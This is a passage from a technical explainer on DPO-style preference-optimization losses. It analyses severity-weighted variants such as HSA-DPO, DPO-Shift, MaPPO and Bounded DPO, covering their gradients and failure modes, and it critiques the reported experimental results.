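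### Using a margin and a temperature together

Khorasani and colleagues combine a margin for preference strength with a scale $q$ for each prompt. A larger $q$ stands for noisier judgments and works like a lower temperature. The margin can go outside or inside the scaling:

$$\frac{\beta\Delta}{q} - m \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\beta\Delta - m}{q}.$$

In the first form, a noisier prompt needs a larger gap to meet the same margin. In the second, the required gap stays at $m/\beta$, and $q$ only determines how sharply the loss rises when the gap falls short. For a signed margin, the optimal scaled gap is $q(\operatorname{logit} p + m)$ in the first form and $q\operatorname{logit} p + m$ in the second. With $p = 0.7$, $m = 3$ and $q = 2$, these are 7.7 and 4.7. If $m$ stands for severity, the second form seems the better choice, since a hard-to-read photograph doesn't make inventing a child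 a worse error.

Learning $q$ from the data is difficult. Doubling $q$, all rewards and all margins leaves the second form unchanged, so only margins in known units can determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that even these are not enough if each margin is the difference between scores for the two responses, as $S(y_l) - S(y_w)$ is. Severity scores of this kind therefore cannot be used to estimate how noisy a prompt is, however many pairs it has. In practice, they train five auxiliary models and fit one small network that predicts $q$, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt.

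Their best version uses the second form and divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 68.0% of comparisons with plain DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on 800, according to a reward model. On AlpacaEval, its length-corrected win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. This version differs from DPO in its margin, scale and treatment of length, so these figures do not show how much the margin contributes.

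## Severity applied only to the rejected response

A pair weight, a margin and a per-pair temperature change the size of a pair's gradient and leave its direction alone. HSA-DPO, the severity-aware loss from Xiao and colleagues, changes the direction too. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the severity score $S$ and leaves the chosen response's log-ratio as it is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - S\,u(y_l)\,]\big).$$

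Here $S$ is the average severity over the sentences of the rejected response, and $S = 1$ gives plain DPO. The loss is meant to penalize responses more strongly the more severe their hallucinations are, and early in training it does. But the coefficient also changes which outcomes have a low loss. With $S = 3$, the loss can be low even when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

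### How the penalty starts and fades

For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[u(y_w) - S\,u(y_l)]\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - S\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The score appears both in the bracket and inside the logistic function. Alqahtani and colleagues specify that it multiplies the rejected response's log-probability under both the trained model and the reference model. Both log-ratios are therefore still zero when training starts, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

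At that point, only the $S$ in the bracket matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen caption's factor is 0.05 in both bicycle pairs. The rejected caption's factor is 0.05 in the color pair ($S = 1$) and 0.15 in the child pair ($S = 3$). The invented child therefore gets three times the penalty of the wrong color, while the correct caption gets no extra support.

The $S$ inside the logistic function then works against the one in the bracket. Suppose the chosen response keeps its original probability, so $u(y_w) = 0$, while the rejected response becomes less probable. The table gives the gradient factor on the rejected response, $\beta S\,\sigma(\beta S\,u(y_l))$:

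| $u(y_l)$ | $S = 0.6$ | $S = 1$ (plain DPO) | $S = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| −10 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| −20 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| −30 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

With $S = 3$, each unit of decrease in $u(y_l)$ counts three times, so the loss flattens early. The penalty drops below that of plain DPO once $u(y_l)$ reaches about −6.9, when the rejected response has a thousandth of its original probability. With $S = 0.6$, the penalty is lower than in plain DPO until $u(y_l)$ reaches about −16. The mildest errors could therefore end up the most suppressed in a long training run. A high per-pair temperature has the same drawback, and the two formulas for the rejected response are identical as long as $u(y_w)$ stays at zero.

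The loss can also be written as plain DPO with a margin that moves during training:

$$\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - S\,u(y_l)\,] = \beta\Delta - m, \qquad m = \beta\,(S-1)\,u(y_l).$$

For the child pair at $u(y_l) = -10$, the margin is $0.1 \times 2 \times (-10) = -2$. Once the rejected response has lost probability, this margin is negative and requires less separation for worse errors, whereas an ordinary severity margin is positive and requires more. If $S$ is below 1, the margin becomes positive and the required separation increases.

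### The normalizer that no longer cancels

DPO can ignore the normalizer $Z(x)$ because it appears in both rewards with the same coefficient. If severity multiplies only the rejected response's reward, the difference becomes

$$r(x,y_w) - S\,r(x,y_l) = \beta\,[\,u(y_w) - S\,u(y_l)\,] + \beta\,(1-S)\log Z(x).$$

The HSA-DPO loss omits the last term. In the April 2024 first version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues include $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the reward but then apply the severity score only to the log-probability.

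This term need not be small. $\beta\log Z(x)$ lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the highest reward any response can get, so it is on the scale of the rewards themselves. Suppose the chosen response has reward 2, the rejected one has reward 1, and $\beta\log Z(x) = 1.5$. With $S = 3$, the difference between the scaled rewards is $2 - 3 = -1$. The log-ratio terms are $\beta u(y_w) = 0.5$ and $\beta u(y_l) = -0.5$, so the expression inside the HSA-DPO loss is $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$. The missing term is therefore $-1 - 2 = -3$, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

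A partial defense is that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change any Bradley-Terry probability, so one can choose the constant that makes $Z(x) = 1$. The reward is then exactly $\beta u(y)$, with no $Z(x)$ term left over. But this gives zero reward a meaning it doesn't have in plain DPO, namely that the response is exactly as probable as it was under the reference model. Multiplying by 3 lowers a negative reward and raises a positive one, so the same invented child counts against the caption if the caption is less probable than it was under the reference model, and in its favor if it is more probable.

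Even with this convention, the loss is not a Bradley-Terry likelihood. Suppose two responses have rewards −1 and −2, and each has severity 3. The formula gives a probability of $\sigma(-1 + 6) = 99.3\%$ that people prefer the first and $\sigma(-2 + 3) = 73\%$ that they prefer the second. These add up to 172%, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives 73% and 27%. The trained model's log-ratios therefore no longer estimate how people would vote, and the policy that minimizes the loss is no longer guaranteed to be the best one for the reward behind those votes. A severity margin leaves both coefficients at 1, so $Z(x)$ still cancels. The two probabilities still add up to 100% if the margin changes sign when the responses are swapped, but not if it is positive whichever response wins.

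### Low loss for a wrong ranking

Two cases with $\beta = 0.1$ show the practical effect. In the first, the rejected response has severity 3, and both responses have become much less probable, the chosen response even more than the rejected one. In the second, the rejected response has severity 0.6, the average for a five-sentence description with one major error.

| | $u(y_w)$ | $u(y_l)$ | Gap $\Delta$ | Loss, plain DPO | Loss, HSA-DPO |
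|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 3$ | −20 | −10 | −10 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| $S = 0.6$ | −5 | −8 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In the first case, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times lower than under the reference model. Training has made the model worse on this pair, and plain DPO gives the pair a high loss. The HSA-DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times [-20 + 30]) = 0.31$, the same loss that plain DPO gives for a correct ranking with a gap of 10. In the second case, the model has moved in the right direction, but the HSA-DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times [-5 + 4.8]) = 0.70$, slightly above its value at the start of training.

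In general, the loss is below its starting value when $u(y_w) > S\,u(y_l)$. If the rejected response has fallen by 10, plain DPO requires that the chosen one fall by less than 10. With $S = 3$ it may fall by up to 30, and with $S = 0.6$ by no more than 6. As $S$ approaches zero, the chosen response must not fall at all, and the rejected response drops out of the loss. A severity score above 1 is thus lenient toward the chosen response, and a score below 1 is strict. (If the rejected response has become more probable, it is the other way round, but that is less common in DPO training.)

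When both log-ratios change by the same amount, the plain DPO loss stays the same because the gap between them does, but the HSA-DPO loss changes. If both fall from 0 to −10, the plain loss stays at 0.693, while the HSA-DPO loss rises to 0.91 with $S = 0.6$ and falls to 0.13 with $S = 3$. With a score above 1, the model can therefore drive the loss toward zero by making both captions ever less probable, without learning to tell a photograph of one person from a photograph of two. With a score below 1, it can lower the loss by making both captions more probable, but only up to a limit, because no probability exceeds 1.

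The chosen response's likelihood already falls in many DPO runs, an effect called likelihood displacement, and a severity score above 1 rewards that fall. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate even the standard DPO loss, because the logarithm is steeper at low probabilities. A coefficient of 3 on the rejected response would add to that imbalance.

### A constant coefficient below 1

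The clearest evidence on this form of loss comes from *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which aims to reduce likelihood displacement and does not use severity. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair, so its loss is the HSA-DPO loss with a constant $S$. Like HSA-DPO, it omits the normalizer term, though with a coefficient of 0.95 the missing term is only a twentieth of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

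Their theorem compares one training step of this loss with one step of plain DPO. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $c$ for the factor in front of the bracket. A small step changes the chosen response's log-probability by $\eta c\,g_w\cdot(g_w - S g_l)$. Subtracting the same expression with $S = 1$ gives the difference from plain DPO, and the gap works the same way:

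$$\text{chosen response: } \eta c\,(1-S)\,g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{gap: } \eta c\,(1-S)\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive when a step that makes one response more probable also makes the other more probable, as one would expect of two captions that differ in a few words. A coefficient below 1 then leaves the chosen response more probable than plain DPO would, but the gap usually grows more slowly. This result is exact for a very small step at the start of training. Later, $c$ also depends on $S$, and the theorem does not account for this dependence.

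A simple case shows the sizes involved. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5. In units of $\eta c$, the first step has these effects:

| $S$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |

With $S = 3$, the gap grows twice as fast as in plain DPO, but the chosen caption becomes less probable from the first step. A pair weight of 2 would widen the gap by the same amount while raising the chosen caption by 1.0. With $S = 0.6$, the rejected caption's probability hardly changes, and nearly all of the gap comes from the chosen caption.

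Yang and colleagues checked the signs on Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning but without preference training, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. The term for the gap was negative for 81.7%, and its average was several times as large in magnitude as the average overlap. So for most pairs, lowering the coefficient helps the chosen response but reduces the gap by a larger amount. For the other 28.6% of pairs, lowering the coefficient should hurt the chosen response. These figures describe each pair's effect on itself, while in training the gradients of other pairs also move both responses.

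The main experiments used Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, each trained for one pass through the data, with constants from 0.5 to 0.95. Smaller constants kept the chosen responses more probable on held-out pairs but lowered the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. Constants near 1 gave a much better tradeoff. Even 0.99 visibly raised the probability of the chosen responses, with almost no change in ranking accuracy.

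With a coefficient of 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after plain DPO, so the average token of a chosen response was about four times as probable. That is a very large effect for a 5% change in a coefficient. A likely reason is that plain DPO's loss doesn't change when the log-ratios of both responses fall by the same amount. With any coefficient below 1, the loss increases when this happens. Since the log-ratios of whole responses can run into the hundreds, the increase can be large even when the coefficient is close to 1.

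The benefits for the quality of the answers are less clear. Yang and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4o scored the answers:

| Coefficient | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

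Low constants clearly hurt both models. On Llama, three constants (0.8, 0.85 and 0.9) beat plain DPO by up to 0.23 points, but 0.95 fell below it, which suggests the results are quite noisy. On Qwen, no constant beat plain DPO, and the best result came from a schedule that raised the coefficient during training. With 16 settings per model and one test, the best setting would probably score higher than plain DPO by chance alone.

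In a second comparison, a version of Llama 3.3-70B judged pairs of answers while shown the dataset's reference answer, and training with constants near 1 consistently beat plain DPO. But the judge's instructions listed closeness to the reference answer as a criterion, which favors a method that keeps the chosen responses probable.

### Coefficients above 1

Severity scores of 2 and 3 are above 1, a range that Yang and colleagues avoid. When they trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback with a constant of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text, as one would expect if the loss can always fall further by making both responses less probable. They consider constants above 1 safe only if the overlap is negative for the great majority of pairs, in which case a larger constant would raise both the chosen response's probability and the gap. They think this is very rare, since the two responses in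 most preference datasets resemble each other.

They also suggest choosing the coefficient separately for each pair, above 1 where the overlap is negative and below 1 where it is positive, but leave this for future work. Such a rule could easily conflict with severity. The two captions in the child pair share nearly all their words, so their gradients probably have a positive overlap. The rule would then set the coefficient below 1, although the pair's severity score is 3.

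Some severity scores above 1 may be harmless, even though training failed at 1.05 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. All pairs in that experiment had the same coefficient, so every pair rewarded an equal fall in both responses' log-probabilities. In HSA-DPO, pairs with mild errors have scores below 1 and penalize such a fall. A dataset with an average score below 1 may therefore train without trouble even if it contains some 3s. If the average is above 1, the 1.05 experiment is a reason for concern.

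### A coefficient from the reward gap

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rejected response's coefficient at or below 1 but varies it by pair. The coefficient is a measure of preference strength, equal to the difference $D$ between the two responses' reward model scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the largest possible difference gets plain DPO, and the rejected response has little effect on the loss when the scores are nearly tied.

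Their example is a near-tie. A printer prints 17 pages a minute, and the question is how many minutes it takes to print 200 pages. Both responses arrive at 12, and their scores are 0.95 and 0.91, so $D = 0.04$. Lan and colleagues report these log-probabilities:

| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After plain DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
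| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

Plain DPO made a correct answer far less probable to separate it from another correct answer. MaPPO kept the chosen answer slightly more probable than before, but the rejected answer's log-probability still fell by about 278. Its own pair had a coefficient of only 0.04, so most of that fall presumably came from other pairs, through the parameters that all responses share. A low coefficient on one pair therefore doesn't protect a good rejected response when training on the rest of the dataset makes similar text less probable.

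Lan and colleagues present the coefficient as the result of Bayesian reasoning. They add a prior to the DPO likelihood, of the form

$$p = \frac{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}{e^{r_w} + e^{D r_l}},$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards implied by the model being trained. The numerator is the denominator of the Bradley-Terry probability, so the two cancel and leave $\sigma(r_w - D r_l)$. The prior thus seems chosen to produce the loss rather than to express a belief about rewards. It also exceeds 1 whenever $r_l$ is positive and $D$ is below 1, which no probability can do. And they set the reward equal to $\beta u(y)$, so the normalizer term disappears without comment.

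*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defends MaPPO with a different argument. It sets the bracket in the gradient to zero and concludes that training settles at $\log\pi(y_w) = D\log\pi(y_l) + \text{constant}$, which would keep the ratio between the two responses bounded and calibrated. However, two gradients that are proportional at one point don't imply a lasting relation between the log-probabilities. The same steps with $D = 1$ would also give plain DPO a fixed gap, which contradicts the paper's claim that plain DPO has no bound. When the labels are unanimous, neither loss bounds the ratio, because for any $D$ above zero the loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less probable.

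The experimental results for MaPPO are stronger than the theoretical case for it. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, MaPPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% with plain DPO to 30.6%, and on Arena-Hard from 14.2% to 18.4%. But MaPPO's coefficient varies with the reward difference and is also lower on average than plain DPO's, and either change could explain the improvement. The same problem arises with HSA-DPO.

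### HSA-DPO against plain DPO

Xiao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 8,000 pairs for two passes, with low-rank adapters and $\beta = 0.1$. They also trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 pairs whose rejected responses it had generated. For each model, they compared HSA-DPO with plain DPO on several tests. Object HalBench and AMBER check image descriptions for objects that are not in the picture. AMBER's coverage score is the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions. All figures are percentages.

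| | LLaVA-1.5 before | DPO | HSA-DPO | Qwen-VL before | DPO | HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | 46.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 36.0 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are invented | 22.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| AMBER: coverage | 51.0 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.4 |

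HSA-DPO did better than plain DPO on every measure of hallucination in the table, for both models. It also scored slightly higher on question answering and general conversation. Coverage fell a little for both models, so a small part of the reduction in hallucination may come from mentioning fewer things.

Most of the improvement comes from the preference pairs, not the severity scores. On LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object by 41 percentage points, and plain DPO reduced it by 39.6. Xiao and colleagues describe the remaining 1.4 points as a reduction of about 21% relative to plain DPO.

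The differences are also small for tests of this size. The Object HalBench percentages are consistent with a set of 300 descriptions, in which case the LLaVA-1.5 counts would be 20 and 16 faulty descriptions. The standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, which is more than the difference. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the counts would be 43 and 33, and the difference is a little over one standard error. AMBER has about 1,000 images for this task, so the drop from 15.5% to 13.4% is also between one and two standard errors. No single comparison is convincing. Their consistent direction is somewhat more persuasive, but the measures overlap and each model was trained only once with each method.

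If severity scores focus training on the worst errors, the remaining errors should be milder. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4V rate the severity of hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's responses from 0 to 3. The average was 0.65 after plain DPO and 0.60 after HSA-DPO. The paper's April 2024 version gives 0.62 for what appears to be the same HSA-DPO model, since all its benchmark scores are identical. The published difference of 0.05 between the methods is therefore only about 2.5 times the change between versions. The sum and average of the ratings in the earlier version imply that GPT-4V rated only 54 responses.

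A lower average severity could also mean either that serious errors in particular declined or that errors of every kind did. Average severity fell by about 8%, while the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell by 14%. These figures come from different sets of responses, but they don't suggest that severe errors declined faster than others. Separate counts of minor, moderate and major errors would show whether they did.

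### Could a constant have done the same?

The ablation compares HSA-DPO with a version that uses a coefficient of 1 for every pair. If the severity scores do not average 1, the two versions differ in their average coefficient as well as in how the coefficient varies among pairs. *DPO-Shift* shows that changing the average alone can have large effects.

The average score was probably below 1. GPT-4V rated the untrained LLaVA-1.5-13B, which generated the rejected responses, at 0.80. The responses selected for preference pairs each contain at least one detected error, so their average may be somewhat higher. But a five-sentence description needs a total severity above 5, such as two major errors, to score above 1. For most pairs, HSA-DPO would then start with a weaker penalty on the rejected response than plain DPO, although it was meant to penalize severe errors more strongly. Severe errors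 would still start with a larger penalty than mild ones.

However, the April 2024 version describes the sentence scores in the formula as ranging from 1 to 4, although its rubric runs from 0 to 3. If every score was one point higher, an error-free sentence counted as 1, and a description with one major error in five sentences of equal length had a coefficient of 1.6 instead of 0.6. All coefficients would then be at least 1, in the range where Yang and colleagues' model broke down. Xiao and colleagues report no such breakdown, which suggests that the scores ran from 0 to 3, but this evidence is weak because the two experiments used different models, data and learning rates.

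If the average was around 0.8, a constant of 0.8 could plausibly have produced much of the improvement by keeping the chosen responses more probable than plain DPO does. The chosen responses in this dataset are corrected descriptions, so a model that stays closer to them should hallucinate less, whatever the severity scores were. The improvement was small, which fits this explanation but would also fit a modest real benefit from the scores. When Alqahtani and colleagues reran HSA-DPO with the released scores, they found almost no difference from plain DPO.

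Two more runs on the same pairs could separate the explanations. One would set every coefficient to the dataset's average severity score. The other would shuffle the scores among the pairs, like the control suggested earlier for pair weights. HSA-DPO would have to beat both before one could credit the severity scores. Xiao and colleagues' ablation includes neither, though each would have needed little more than another training run of under five hours on four GPUs.

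## What penalizing a rejected response does to the correct text in it

A rejected response with one severe error is mostly correct text. The rejected caption in the child pair is right about the man, the green bicycle and the sidewalk, and in a longer description the wrong words may make up a twentieth of the text. The DPO loss uses only the probability of the complete response, so it penalizes the correct words along with the wrong ones.

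A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$u(y) = \sum_t u_t(y), \qquad u_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The part of the gradient that lowers $u(y_l)$ pushes down on every term in its sum, whether the token is right or wrong.

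### Shared words before and after the error

Both captions in the child pair open with "A man." The gradients from these shared words cancel in plain DPO, but not when a coefficient applies only to the rejected response, as in HSA-DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, the net gradient factor on the shared opening is $0.05\,(1-S)$ at the start of training, which is $-0.1$ for $S = 3$. The model becomes less likely to mention the man, although he is in the photograph. If the only severe error is in the last sentence of a description, nearly all the text may come before it, and with $S = 3$ the loss initially pushes that text down twice as hard as plain DPO pushes a chosen response up. A pair weight, a margin or a per-pair temperature keeps the two coefficients equal, so the gradients from the opening still cancel.

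The words "a green bicycle on the sidewalk" appear in both captions but follow different text. Plain DPO raises their probability after "A man repairs" and lowers it after "A man and a child repair," so a model that still invents the child after training may also be less likely to get the bicycle's color right. Because the same parameters produce both continuations, the decrease also partly cancels the increase.

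Responses can also share an idea without sharing a context. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. One faulty program returns the smallest number instead. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, and so fails only when all the numbers are negative. Suppose the first of two features stands for picking the largest number and the second for the mistaken zero. The correct program is then $(1, 0)$ and the near miss is $(1, 1)$. If both features average zero over the reference model's responses, the first update is proportional to

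$$(1,0) - S\,(1,1) = (1-S,\,-S).$$

Plain DPO corrects the second feature and does not change the first. With $S = 3$, the update is $(-2, -3)$, so training also discourages the first feature, picking the largest number.

### How large the coefficient can be

How much of the downward push reaches the chosen response depends on the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ of the two log-probabilities. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition under which a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive, and $q = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ the ratio of their lengths. For a rejected-side coefficient $S$, the condition becomes

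$$\frac{\rho}{q} \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho\,q}.$$

If $S$ is above this range, both responses become less probable, and if it is below, both become more probable. With gradients of equal length and $\rho = 0.5$, the range is 0.5 to 2. With $\rho = 0.8$, which is plausible for captions that differ in a few words, it shrinks to 0.8 to 1.25. A severity score of 3 then makes the correct caption less probable, and a score of 0.6 makes the faulty one more probable. Plain DPO, where $S = 1$, can also fall outside the range. For example, if the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen response's and $\rho = 0.6$, the upper limit is 0.83, so plain DPO makes the chosen response less probable.

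Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which multiplies one gradient and divides the other by the same factor so that both have equal length, without changing the value of the loss. If calibration were applied to each HSA-DPO pair separately, it would remove $S$ from the balance between the two responses and leave a pair weight of $\sqrt{S}$ at the start of training. In practice the method uses running averages over many steps, so it would mainly cancel the average severity and preserve differences between pairs.

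For Mistral-7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, calibration raised the average score on six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. This gain looks suspicious because the uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on the ARC science questions, near chance, but solved 37.6% of the GSM8K math problems, about as many as the models that trained normally. Its scores on three of the six tests also match, to two decimals, those of a run with a different method that solved no math problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, which is probably a better guide to the benefit of calibration.

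*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* reports an independent test on Qwen2.5-14B, trained to write programs. When the rejected programs came from a 3-billion-parameter model, calibration raised the share of pairs in which the chosen program kept its original probability from 12.5% to 18.6%. The trained model solved 64.3% of new problems on the first attempt with or without calibration. When the rejected programs came from the trained model itself, the share of pairs in which the chosen program kept its probability fell from 5.3% to 1.0%, and first-attempt accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.2%. Even in the best case, both the chosen and rejected programs became less probable in over 80% of pairs.

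### Near misses as rejected responses

The main experiment in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* tests which wrong answers make good rejected responses. Qwen2.5 models first learned to imitate correct programs written by GPT-4o. They were then trained with DPO on new problems. The chosen response was another correct GPT-4o program, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected programs varied. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 new problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved, averaged over four random samples or with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

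| Training after the first imitation stage | Random samples | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of the chosen programs, no rejected ones | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| DPO, rejected programs from a 3B model | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| DPO, rejected programs from the original 14B model | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| DPO, rejected programs from the trained model itself | 58.2 | 63.3 |

After DPO training against its own mistakes, the model produced worse programs under random sampling than it had before. These mistakes are often near misses to which the model already assigns high probability. Greedy decoding improved, however, so the model had not simply lost its ability to program. Probability may have moved from good programs to various worse ones.

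A second experiment held the amount of error roughly constant. For each problem, one model wrote eight faulty programs, and the researchers chose among them by their probability under the reference model. They kept only problems where the alternatives passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. For all five source models, less probable rejected programs gave better results than more probable ones, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The fraction of failed tests is a crude severity score, so rejected responses with equal scores can differ in how useful they are for training.

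Damage to shared content is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't measure it directly. The chosen programs' log-probability fell by 6.8 on average when the rejected programs came from the model itself and by 10.2 when they came from the 3B model, even though training with the 3B model's programs gave better results. Using random gibberish as the rejected response removes all shared content, but for the three larger models (14B, 32B and 72B) it did only about as well as using no rejected response.

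### Why the rejected response can dominate

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the values that *Rethinking DPO* uses to plot the loss. Raising the chosen response all the way to 1 adds $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ to the gap. Cutting the rejected response to 0.001 adds 4.6, and since the logarithm has no lower limit, further cuts can add any amount. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains this imbalance:

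$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

As $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ grows without limit for any $\beta$ below 1. The loss can then approach its minimum whatever happens to the chosen response, as long as it keeps some probability.

Bounded DPO, the remedy in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

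$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[u(y_w) - \log(\lambda e^{u(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the rejected response can add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the bracket. For a single pair, the loss can then stay below its starting value only if the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. With many pairs this guarantee no longer holds for each one, because the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises.

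The bound also makes the penalty fade quickly. The effective coefficient on the rejected response is $\lambda e^{u(y_l)}/(\lambda e^{u(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda)$. It starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.09 once the response has lost nine tenths of its probability, which is a small loss for a response of several hundred tokens. After that, training mostly imitates the chosen response. Setting $\lambda$ closer to 1 for severe errors would make the penalty last longer, since the rejected response could contribute as much as 3.0 at $\lambda = 0.95$. However, the paper tests only the same $\lambda$ for every pair.

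Bounded DPO scored higher than plain DPO in all three comparisons. On IFEval, a test with 541 instructions, it scored 27.2 against 25.3 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 74.3 against 72.7 with the 7B version. On GSM8K, the smaller model solved 30.0% of problems after bounded DPO and 27.5% after plain DPO. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the IFEval differences are about the size of the sampling error.

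### Rejected responses far from the current model

The division by $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ exaggerates the imbalance because training adjusts a network's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, point out that for a choice among separate options, the gradient of an option's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) is $1-\pi$. This is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, 0.99 at 0.01, and never more than 1. The update therefore stays bounded as the option becomes improbable, but it doesn't fade. If training keeps applying a fixed penalty to the same response, that response's probability shrinks exponentially.

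Huo and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty on responses that the current model already finds improbable. Their weight is 1 down to some threshold probability and then falls in proportion to $\pi^{k}$, where the exponent $k$ sets how fast. The shrinking factor in plain DPO has a similar effect. If the chosen response stays at its original probability and the rejected one becomes very improbable, then

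$$\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \sigma(\beta u(y_l)) \approx \left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, though, the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 only after the rejected response becomes ten billion times less probable. If both responses become less probable in the same proportion, the DPO penalty doesn't shrink at all, whereas the weight from Huo and colleagues still falls.

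They also prove that, with fixed weights, the model can settle at a stable point if the negative updates have less total weight than the positive ones. If the totals are equal, it generally keeps drifting, and if the negative updates have more weight, no stable point exists. In a severity-aware loss, the rejected-side coefficient sets this balance within each pair. The theorem doesn't cover DPO exactly, since DPO's weights change during training, but it is consistent with DPO-Shift's breakdown at a constant coefficient of 1.05.

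In a language experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value. The new method solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 8.5% for DPO. Only 66% of the DPO model's outputs were valid expressions, against 99% for the new method. This suggests that DPO damaged a more basic ability than choosing between right and wrong answers. But the DPO model started from a different checkpoint and the two losses differ in more than the fading penalty, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. A model trained only to imitate the correct solutions, which is a closer comparison, solved 14.0% within eight attempts.

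These results seem to conflict with *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, where less probable rejected responses were more useful. The rejected responses in that paper were ordinary programs, and the model was trained on each of them once, whereas Huo and colleagues study responses that repeated penalties have already made improbable. A rejected response may thus be most useful when it is somewhat unlikely under the current model, and a severity score doesn't measure that likelihood.

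### Penalizing only the wrong words

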